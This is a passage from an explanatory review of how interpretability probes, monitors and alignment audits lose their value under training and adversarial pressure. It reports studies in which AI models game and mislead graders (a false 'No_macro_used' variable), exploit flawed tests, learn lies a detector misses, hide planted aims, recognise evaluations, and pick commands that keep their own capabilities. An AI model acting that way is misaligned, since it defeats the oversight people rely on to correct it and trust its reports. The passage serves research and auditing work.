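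The researchers took prompts that the model had refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. They subtracted the average activations for the earlier answers from those for the later ones to get a direction for the change in behaviour. Adding this direction to the earlier model made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. They then made a similar vector for each of the 378,000 training pairs (accepted answer minus rejected answer) and ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched the direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

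Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent on 120 separate prompts. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78 per cent, with a small loss in maths performance. Another language model scored the answers, so behaviour improved, not only the probe's reading. Answers from 4 of the 20 models used to generate the data were especially responsible for the harmful answers, and leaving those out reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent.

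This is stronger evidence of genuine repair than the results for preventative steering, because the researchers changed a plausible cause of the behaviour, retrained the model and measured the behaviour separately. But even the best version left about a sixth of the harmful answers, so passing an audit afterwards should not be taken to mean that the flaw is gone. The paper version, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), notes that the researchers tested only OLMo 2 and one type of preference training.

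### How quickly the evidence weakens

The value of a clean audit after an intervention depends mostly on how often the developer's changes are cosmetic. Consider again a test that passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Let q be the share of models still misaligned after a revision in which the revision has hidden the signal. All of these pass, so the pass rate for misaligned models rises to 0.1 + 0.9q. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

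likelihood ratio = 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

The table compares the result if 10 per cent of revised models are aligned, as in the earlier example, with the result if a better-informed revision raises this to 40 per cent.

| Share of misaligned models with a hidden signal (q) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned, 10% base rate | Chance that a passing model is aligned, 40% base rate |
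|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 34% | 76% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 24% | 65% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 52% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 9% | 38% |

A 10 per cent share of cosmetic repairs is enough to cut the ratio by almost half. But a developer who understands the cause of a problem can still do better than one who resamples. If the revision raises the base rate of aligned models to 40 per cent, a passing model has a 52 per cent chance of being aligned, compared with 50 per cent under resampling, even when half of the misaligned models have a hidden signal.

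The number of revisions matters less than what they change. But if each recipe builds on the previous one, a change that hides the signal will usually carry over to later models, and q can rise with every round.

Auditors can't observe q directly, but they can check whether behaviour changes along with the signal. If the signal improves and the unwanted behaviour continues, the repair is cosmetic. If both improve, a genuine repair is more likely, especially if the developer makes the change in several steps and the two improve together at each step. Goodfire's researchers removed different amounts of data, which allows this comparison. Behaviour and signal can even move in opposite directions during training, with a score based on the model's text improving while an internal score for the same trait gets worse.

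The behavioural tests need to include situations similar to the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversations. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. These models could also pass the standard questions but fail when the prompt contained cues related to code. A developer who responds to a failed audit by adding examples of honest answers could get a similar result, where neither the signal nor the standard behavioural tests reveal the remaining problem.

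Auditors also need to repeat the behavioural tests after any further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports experiments on five models in which researchers built a steering direction into the weights. After routine fine-tuning, the change to the weights was still there, even in runs where the old behaviour had returned. An auditor who checked only the weights for that change would have missed the return of the old behaviour.

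Hidden deception may produce no visible behaviour to compare. In that case, auditors can plant a known deceptive behaviour in several test models, apply the developer's revision to each, and count how often the probe's score falls while the deception continues. They can use this to estimate q, although a revision may affect a planted behaviour differently from one the model learned in ordinary training.

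## When an agent's own aims shape the signal (adversarial Goodhart)

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent shapes the measure M to serve its own aims. In the other three variants, an audit can mislead even if everyone involved wants it to be accurate. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, explains that anyone who optimises a proxy gives adversaries a reason to make their own goals coincide with it. Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

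### Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by where the agent's motive comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal from the regulator's, and it applies its own selection pressure knowing the regulator will select on M. The damage still comes through the mechanisms of the other three variants.

They relate this closely to Campbell's law, which takes its name from the social scientist Donald Campbell. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) starts from the observation that projects to improve society often don't have their intended effects. The law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with one equation for the regulator (R) and one for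 the agent (A):

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

Suppose a development team chooses which models to submit for an audit that scores each model as G_R + X. G_R is how free the model is of deception, and X is anything else that raises its score, such as a habit of giving short answers. The team's goal is G_A, how well the model sells. Each of the three is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The team submits only models for which G_A and X are equal. The submitted models sell no better on average than the rest, so someone who checked only their sales would notice nothing odd. If the audit passes models that score at least 0, two thirds of those that pass sell well. If it passes only models that score 2, all of them do. A stricter audit therefore serves the team's goal better. In this example it serves the auditor too, but the auditor would lose out if the features that make a model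 sell also made it deceptive.

In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering an incentive, which adds the metric M to the agent's existing goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises M through a cause the regulator overlooked. If a company pays a bonus for clean audits, an engineer may discover that shorter answers lower the probe's score. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, as when an engineer trains twenty models and submits the one with the cleanest score.

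### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be very useful. It also points out that the category is about agents, while regressional and extremal Goodhart have statistical definitions. Mixing kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post's author eventually accepted the mixed definitions as probably the best anyone can do and kept the category, but still wanted to divide it further.

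Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he had called the treatment in his paper with Garrabrant incomplete and too focused on one agent and one regulator. He tentatively proposed five types of failure there, including filtering, in which someone controls which evidence another agent sees, and accidental steering, in which someone changes the system for unrelated reasons and spoils another agent's measure. He also redefined adversarial misalignment as exploiting gaps in an opponent's model of the situation, as chess engines do when they choose the openings their opponent plays worst.

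The adversarial category is useful even if adversarial effects always work through the other mechanisms, because it predicts a different pattern of errors. Noise can make a model look better or worse than it is, and so can a probe that has shifted after retraining. An agent that wants a clean result pushes the errors towards a pass, and it may adapt when auditors replace the probe.

### Gradient descent and the development team

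Gradient descent doesn't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of such an agent, because it has no goal apart from the loss and no knowledge of what the auditors will do. It can look like one because a training loss with an audit penalty has the same form as the agent's goal in a cobra effect (the old goal plus M), and it may reduce the penalty in ways nobody anticipated. But if the audit signal is part of the loss, the developer put it there, and any Goodhart effect is causal or extremal.

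If the developer removes the signal from the loss, gradient descent stops optimizing it, although other training may still change it by accident. But an agent that wanted to pass the audit would keep trying, and gradient descent could produce a model that is such an agent.

A development team is an agent in the ordinary sense. It may lose months of work if a model fails, and it often decides which audits to run and which results to trust. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) wrote that a government administration committed in advance to a reform "cannot tolerate learning of failure". This applies to AI developers only by analogy. Money can have a similar effect. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* gives the example of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, where bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the figures.

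A team can mislead auditors without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs three independent audits, each of which passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The model passes two and fails one. The team sincerely concludes that the failed audit was unreliable and reports only the other two. If 10 per cent of models are aligned, a reader who thinks there were only two audits will put the chance that this one is aligned at 90 per cent, when the chance given all three results is only 50 per cent.

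### Could a model have an aim that survives retraining?

The model itself can be the adversary only if it has an aim that survives retraining, knows or infers that auditors are examining it, and can affect the signal.

Whether an aim can survive depends on how much of the training the developer repeats. If the developer starts from scratch, the failed model can influence its successor only if some of its outputs end up in the new training data. Otherwise the new model would have to develop such an aim on its own. If the developer repeats only the last stage, an aim from an earlier stage may persist. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' models could still misbehave in response to certain cues after further training on harmless examples.

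A model with an aim might also protect that aim by behaving well during training, since training is then less likely to change it. Garrabrant's main AI example of adversarial Goodhart is a version of this. In his example, the developer wants an AI that will always do what humans want, but can observe only what the AI does while it is too weak to take over.

A behaviour that survives training doesn't necessarily reflect an aim, though. Choosing different actions in different situations to achieve the same end would be stronger evidence of one. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one suggestive case from a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. A model correctly worked out which commands would remove its own capabilities, then chose the opposite ones. But one episode doesn't show that the model would keep such an aim through further training.

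Researchers can plant a hidden aim in a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit 47 supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this. One hidden aim can therefore explain dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Because the aim was planted, the audit can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces hidden aims.

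### Do models recognise audits?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini often wrote in their chains of thought that they suspected they were being tested, and that safety training made this more common.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original.

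For *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each, and counted the transcript if a grader found that at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised the test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with below 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai. On seven of the ten evaluations, the model never said that it recognised the test. It said so in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer.

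The researchers couldn't check these results against what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure moved as expected. On all six evaluations they tried, it rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

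The percentages are useful mainly for comparing evaluations. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less recognition of the test than the model had openly stated, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a figure of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they question whether it is a belief. It could instead represent artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting, and the same checks would have given the same results. They argue that NLA training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does. Their objection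 seems especially relevant to SWE-bench, where some of the descriptions counted as recognition were only statements that the task matched the benchmark's format.

Recognising a test can affect behaviour, however. The Decoder reports that in the OpenAI and Apollo study, covert actions became more common when researchers removed signs of test awareness from the reasoning, and less common when they added such signs. But a model that recognises a behavioural test may not know that auditors will read its activations. To act on that knowledge, it would also need some idea of what they measure, which it could perhaps learn from published research in its training data.

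### Can a model affect the signal?

Models seem to have some access to their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite research in which models could sometimes report the content of a vector researchers had added to their activations. Other work suggests that models can also control these states to some extent, though not reliably. Neither finding shows that a model could keep a deception probe's score low while continuing to deceive.

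During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The model's text never mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions of its activations did, and they presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader. If the descriptions are right, the model tried to influence the grader without saying so, but the attempt was still detectable in its activations.

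The audit of the planted model gave a similar result. According to Anthropic, an auditing agent without access to the training data found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with NLAs, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. Training the model to conceal its aim had therefore left some trace of it in the activations. But the agent still missed the aim in most runs. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs that read a later layer described individual biases without mentioning reward models, the idea that connected them.

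The premise that a model can control the signal is therefore the least supported of the three for current models. The premises may become true together, since a more capable model would probably be better at both recognising audits and responding to them.

### How the evidence weakens

With ordinary errors, auditors can gain confidence by running several independent audits. This works much less well if some models pass all of them for the same reason. Let s be the share of misaligned models that can recognise and pass any audit. Suppose the other misaligned models pass each audit 10 per cent of the time and aligned models pass 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. After a model passes n audits:

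likelihood ratio = 0.9ⁿ / [s + (1 − s) × 0.1ⁿ]

| Audits passed | Ratio if s = 0 | Ratio if s = 5% | Ratio if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 729 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 531,441 | 10.6 | 2.7 |

If s is 5 per cent, the third audit adds very little, and passing six audits is weaker evidence of alignment than passing two. Aligned models occasionally fail by accident and adversarial ones never do, so after enough passes, each further pass makes it more likely that the model is adversarial.

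The scores would not reveal this. A model that passed by luck will probably score worse in a second audit, and a probe that has shifted will miss labelled examples from the new model. An adversarial model would do well in both audits, and the probe could still catch every planted example if the planted models did not try to control their activations. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers know the truth about a hidden aim only when they planted it, which they have not done in a model intended for release.

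The decline in the value of audits would also depend more on what models can do than on how often a developer revises the training recipe. Audits might remain informative through many revisions, then lose most of their value when the developer trains a more capable model.

In the worst case, misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, so a pass is evidence of misalignment. This could happen because an aligned model has no reason to control its activations, and may raise an alarm by considering deception for harmless reasons. Suppose 10 per cent of models are aligned, and that 90 per cent of aligned models and 99 per cent of misaligned ones pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is aligned from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent, while a failure raises it to about 53 per cent. A developer that discarded every failed model would discard more aligned models than misaligned ones.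 If a stricter threshold cut the pass rate of aligned models to 50 per cent but didn't change that of misaligned models, a pass would lower the chance to about 5 per cent.

### Secrecy and variety

Garrabrant suggests keeping proxies secret, just as an employer might not tell staff how it measures their performance. He thinks this may work against ordinary adversaries but probably not against superintelligent ones. His only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to interfere. He stresses that this isn't a good plan.

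Keeping audits secret gives a model less information about what auditors measure, and realistic prompts may make audits harder to distinguish from ordinary use. But some information can still leak through published research and the revisions that follow failed audits. Secrecy can also make it easier for a development team to choose which audits count, because outsiders can't notice a missing result from an audit they never knew about. An outside auditor could hold the full list of audits and keep it out of the training data.

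Using varied audits makes it harder for a model to control every signal at once, and checking both text and activations also helps. In the Mythos Preview episode, the forbidden macro and the false variable were visible in the code, but only the activations gave signs of reasoning about a grader. However, adding audits helps against adversarial models only if it reduces s, and adding more probes on the same layer probably would not.

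Evidence from outside the model may help more. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as really being a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A model can't alter data it has already been trained on, so this kind of check doesn't depend on its cooperation. But Anthropic warns that the data behind a hidden aim may be extremely rare, and that some aims may not come from any specific data.

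## Experiments that use probe scores as a training signal

Several research groups have trained models on probe scores and then measured the models' behaviour and the probes' accuracy. This puts more pressure on a probe than revising a training recipe between audits does, so the experiments can show what may happen to a signal under pressure, but not how often it happens in real audits. They also test a kind of training that Mowshowitz's rule would forbid.

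### How a probe score enters training

Suppose a model writes an answer y with probability p(y), and a probe gives that answer a cost c(y), which is higher if the answer looks more deceptive. The expected cost is the sum of p(y) × c(y) over all possible answers. A small change to the model's weights can alter it in two ways:

change in expected cost ≈ Σ c(y) × Δp(y) + Σ p(y) × Δc(y)

The first sum covers changes in how often the model gives each answer. The second covers changes in the score of the same answer, which happen when the activations behind it change. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use an equation of this kind in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* to explain why the training method matters.

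When a probe's score is part of the loss, training backpropagates through the probe and can lower the score without changing a word of the answer. If a developer instead uses the score as a reward or a penalty, the training algorithm treats it as a fixed number and only makes some answers more likely and others less likely. A filter is weaker still, because it drops flagged answers from the training batch and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a penalty pushes the model away from them. Developers can also use a probe earlier, to help decide which of two answers to label as better in preference data.

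The results also depend on which model's activations the probe reads. If it reads the model being trained, its score for a given text can change even without backpropagation through the probe, because every update changes the weights. If it reads a frozen copy of the original model, the same text always gets the same score, and training can lower the score only by changing the text.

### When undetected lies earn the most

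In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to label preference data. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies an incident that the prompt describes.

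In one experiment, researchers fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 5 per cent of the examples. They then simulated labellers who value a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe catches at −1, and a lie it misses at 2, so an undetected lie always scored higher than the truth.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a model using fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With detectors that caught less than about 70 per cent of lies, GRPO produced models that lied more than 85 per cent of the time. With a detector that caught 95 per cent, 8 per cent of the model's answers were lies. DPO kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detection.

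If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies at random earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average, which is more than the reward for the truth only if t is below one third. But GRPO with a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies produced a model that lied in 93 per cent of its answers. The model had probably learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. A model trained with DPO had much less opportunity to find such lies, because it never tried out new answers during training.

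Penalising KL divergence from the starting model, as GRPO usually does, also helped. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, a stronger penalty moved the lie rate towards zero. With a weak penalty, the model gave formulaic answers, about 90 per cent of which were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies. The penalty probably worked because the starting model was already fairly honest, so a developer whose starting model is deceptive shouldn't expect the same benefit.

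At the threshold used in training, the original probe missed almost all of the dishonest models' lies. Many of these lies still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's main results don't include a freshly trained probe. Their detector always read the original model's activations, so training could not have changed how it scored a given text. Extremal Goodhart is the best explanation, since the lies' scores were distributed differently from those of both the honest and the deceptive answers in the dataset.

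### Penalties, filters and the payoff from cheating

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark, covers reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that let the model redefine the function that tested its code. The original model exploited this flaw or tried to in 0.09 per cent of cases. After training without any intervention, models exploited it in 79 per cent of evaluation cases.

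The researchers trained against a linear probe without backpropagating through it. None of three training runs ended in reward hacking when they penalised the answers the probe flagged, but one of three did when they filtered those answers out. Even a perfect filter, based on the true labels, left a hacking rate of 0.9 per cent. One likely reason is that it didn't discourage related behaviour, such as redefining the test function alongside a correct solution. A filter that removes most of a batch can also make hacking worse, because the few cheating answers it misses then have a large influence on the update.

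A penalty has to be large enough that cheating earns less than an honest wrong answer. In this benchmark a correct solution earned 3 points, and almost any answer earned another 0.5 for its format. If a monitor catches a share t of cheating answers and subtracts p points from each, cheating earns 3.5 − tp on average, so p must exceed 3/t to bring this below the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. With a simulated monitor that caught 90 per cent of cheating, the penalty needed to be above 3.33 but was only 3. Cheating therefore earned 0.8 on average, and it spread in one run.

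*HACKTRACE* (2026) also reports that the size of the penalty matters. With a penalty weight of 2 or more, 16 to 17 per cent of attempts were honest solutions that passed hidden tests. With a weight of 0.5, 6 per cent were, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without a penalty.

When a simulated monitor makes random errors, the failure is closest to regressional Goodhart, because training reinforces answers that pass by luck. Real monitors seem to fail differently. In the *Steering RL Training* runs that ended in reward hacking, monitors lost an average of about 16 points of accuracy during training, while in the other runs their accuracy changed little. This average covers only a few runs and includes language models used as judges as well as probes. The researchers didn't train a fresh probe afterwards.

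The probe penalty's perfect record also came from only three runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran each method ten times and trained for longer. Most runs with a basic probe penalty still ended in reward hacking. They fitted this probe to other kinds of data, while the earlier one was fitted to examples of cheating on the same programming problems. Probes fitted to examples from the same task suppressed cheating in the newer experiments, so the quality of the examples may explain much of the difference.

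Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for training to exploit. They also found that training could make a probe less accurate, even without backpropagation through the probe, by changing both the model's answers and the activations behind them. Moving to answers that the probe handles badly is extremal Goodhart, while changing the activations for the same answer is causal Goodhart. Using a probe's score only as a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will keep working.

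### Training through the probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two methods, one that only ranks answers and one that backpropagates through the probe. They used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model without safety training, and asked it to respond to toxic online comments.

For the ranking method, Wehner and Fritz generated five responses to each comment, used the probe to choose the least and most toxic, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic responses fell from 23 to 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when an ordinary text classifier was used in the same way. After training with the probe, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.977 and freshly trained probes reached 0.926, whereas fresh probes reached 0.770 after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking answers by the probe may lead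 the model to preserve the distinction that the probe detects.

For the second method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss. The model gave toxic responses 35 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without the probe. With only 100 test prompts per model, this difference could easily be chance. The original probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fresh probes reached 0.973. This looks like mild causal Goodhart, since the signal changed a little and the behaviour hardly changed. Both experiments used a single random seed, and their results are noisy.

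Fel and colleagues at Goodfire found a much larger effect on the original probe. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target, and the prompt told the model not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted from the reward a score based on the model's activations, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of problems without doing so. A filter based on whether the model had opened the file succeeded in only one of three runs.

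The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, where a separate file was forbidden. Models trained on the number problems without the penalty opened that file 99 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for models trained with it.

The researchers tested the original probe by running stored examples through the trained models. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 on models trained by backpropagating through its score, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 on models trained without backpropagating through it. Assuming equal false positive and false negative rates, the probe's likelihood ratio fell from 49 to 1.3 with backpropagation and to between 6.7 and 9 without it. Newly fitted linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

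The model behaved just as well with backpropagation as without it, so training did repair the behaviour on this task, even where the original probe stopped working. An auditor who relied on that probe would have got a clean result that provided almost no evidence, even though the model had improved. This is causal Goodhart, because training changed the link between the behaviour and the signal.

Fel and colleagues then trained two models to give fewer harmful answers. One was a version of Llama with its refusals removed. In the table, the harm score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the AUROC of the original probe.

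| Model | Training | Harm score | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Backpropagation through a probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Backpropagation through a probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

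The two methods also used different directions in the activations, which could have affected the comparison. But when the researchers used the same probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Fresh linear probes also recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates of training through the probe. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, but fresh probes still worked. These figures come from one seed per setting.

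### Scores from a frozen copy

A frozen copy protects the probe from changes in the model's activations, but training can still produce strange text. When Fel and colleagues trained for much longer with a reward from a frozen copy, the models began to give long moralising answers or repeated refusals, which had low harm scores but were not useful. This is extremal Goodhart in the text, though the probe could still be fairly accurate on ordinary answers.

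In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), another Goodfire group, aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma 3 12B to review its own claims, using probes on a frozen copy of the model. One set of probes flagged claims that were likely to be false. The model chose to maintain, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. The researchers had trained the probes on labels from a larger model with web search, which was about 90 times as expensive to run per correction as the probes.

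The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, but Prasad and colleagues attribute only 10 percentage points of this to the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. They attribute another 35 to inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the last 13 to the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probe to choose the best.

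Goodfire reports in *Features as Rewards*, its post about the paper, that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. The system depended on this when it chose between corrections. The paper's main results show no clear Goodhart failure, and they don't include a comparison with a freshly trained probe. Choosing the highest of 32 scores would normally cause some regressional Goodhart, so the winning score probably overstates the quality of the correction.

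### Penalising how a model reaches an answer

Because a probe can read a concept that the model doesn't use, Fel and colleagues also penalised reliance on a concept. Let s be the amount by which the model prefers one answer to another, v the direction for sycophancy, and z the model's activation along that direction. Their most successful penalty on language models was the average of:

(slope of s along v × z)²

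The penalty is zero if changing the amount of sycophancy represented does not affect the preference. It is also zero if z is zero, so training can satisfy the penalty by removing the concept from that layer. In an experiment on images of birds, training with this version of the penalty removed information about the background, while training with a version without z left that information readable.

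The reliance penalty was tested on OLMo 3 7B, which becomes more sycophantic during preference training. Sycophancy was measured by how often the model abandoned its answer when a user objected. Fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples looked sycophantic, and removing up to 30,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept most of the training's other benefits. Penalties also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

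The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a freshly trained probe still had a perfect AUROC. Training through a model's internals doesn't always destroy the original signal. The small loss is another example of causal Goodhart, because the model's representation of sycophancy shifted during training.

Refitting can fail if it becomes part of the training process. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly estimated and removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature during training. With at least 20 steps between estimates, the feature returned in a form that a linear probe could read. With 10 steps or fewer, the network still used the feature to make its predictions, but a linear probe explained at most 1.4 per cent of the feature's variance, while a nonlinear probe explained 99 per cent.

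### Conditions that went with genuine improvement

Detectors helped in several experiments, provided they were accurate on the behaviour that training could produce. Accuracy before training was not enough, as the basic probes in the larger programming experiment show. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, strong limits on drift from an honest model, and training methods that explore less. They also recommend checking the result with a monitor that was not used in the labelling.

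Whether a model can earn a high reward honestly may matter just as much. In the number problems, the prompt gave a range and the target was always its lowest value, so a model could earn full marks without opening the forbidden file. Wong and colleagues found that including easier programming problems reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, by contrast, a truthful answer always earned a lower reward than an undetected lie.

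The explanation in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* is that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. When an honest strategy does nearly as well as cheating, the probe only has to make cheating slightly less rewarding. It has to withstand a lot of optimization pressure if the model can only do well by defeating it. According to the post, methods that keep retraining the probe during training are more worrying, which fits the result from the artificial network.

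These conditions are probably not sufficient. The studies used different models, tasks and probes, and none varied all the conditions together. The trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 12 billion or fewer. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models in Goodfire's latest paper are roughly 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold at the larger scale. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, since it rents interpretability tools to other AI companies and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

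Most of the experiments also used behaviour that researchers could recognise from the output, such as toxic language or opening a file, so they could check whether training had fixed the behaviour or only improved the probe score. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment in which training mostly produced obvious cheating. The model almost never tried to cheat in more hidden ways, so training had little chance to reinforce them. Good results on visible cheating may therefore not carry over to deception that the output doesn't reveal.

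## Whether audits kept out of training stay informative

A held-out audit is one whose results the developer uses neither in training nor in choosing between training recipes. Because no training has pushed models towards passing it, it may still separate aligned models from misaligned ones after training has made another audit signal unreliable.

Suppose a developer trains on a probe until every model passes it, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1. The auditors also have a held-out audit that passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If 10 per cent of models are aligned, a model that passes the held-out audit has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If training on the probe also made more models aligned, raising their share to 25 per cent, that chance rises to 75 per cent. The developer then benefits from training on the probe and still has evidence from the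 held-out audit.

### Shared blind spots and joint degradation

This calculation assumes that the held-out audit makes its errors independently of the probe, so that a misaligned model that gets past the probe is no more likely than any other misaligned model to get past the held-out audit. The two should still often agree, because both are meant to detect the same property.

Two audits can share blind spots even before training. Suppose each one misses 10 per cent of misaligned models, but the held-out audit misses half of the models that the probe misses. Auditors who tested the held-out audit on ordinary misaligned models would measure a miss rate of 10 per cent and not detect the overlap. If training on the probe then turns every misaligned model into a kind that the probe misses, the held-out audit will miss half of them. Its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and a pass raises the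 probability that a model is aligned from a base rate of 10 per cent to only about 17 per cent. To detect the overlap, auditors have to test the held-out audit on models that the probe has missed.

Training against one audit can also make another less accurate, even if the two had no blind spots in common at the start. For example, training against a monitor that reads the model's answers might change the model's writing style, and a probe fitted to the old style might then stop working. No test of the original model can rule this out, because the damage happens during training.

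### Training against one monitor and measuring the rest

In July 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety group, published a direct test of whether monitors degrade together. The group trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on short programming problems. The model earned a point if its code passed a test it could see, so it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected answer. Models that didn't cheat solved only about 60 per cent of the problems, so cheating could earn more points.

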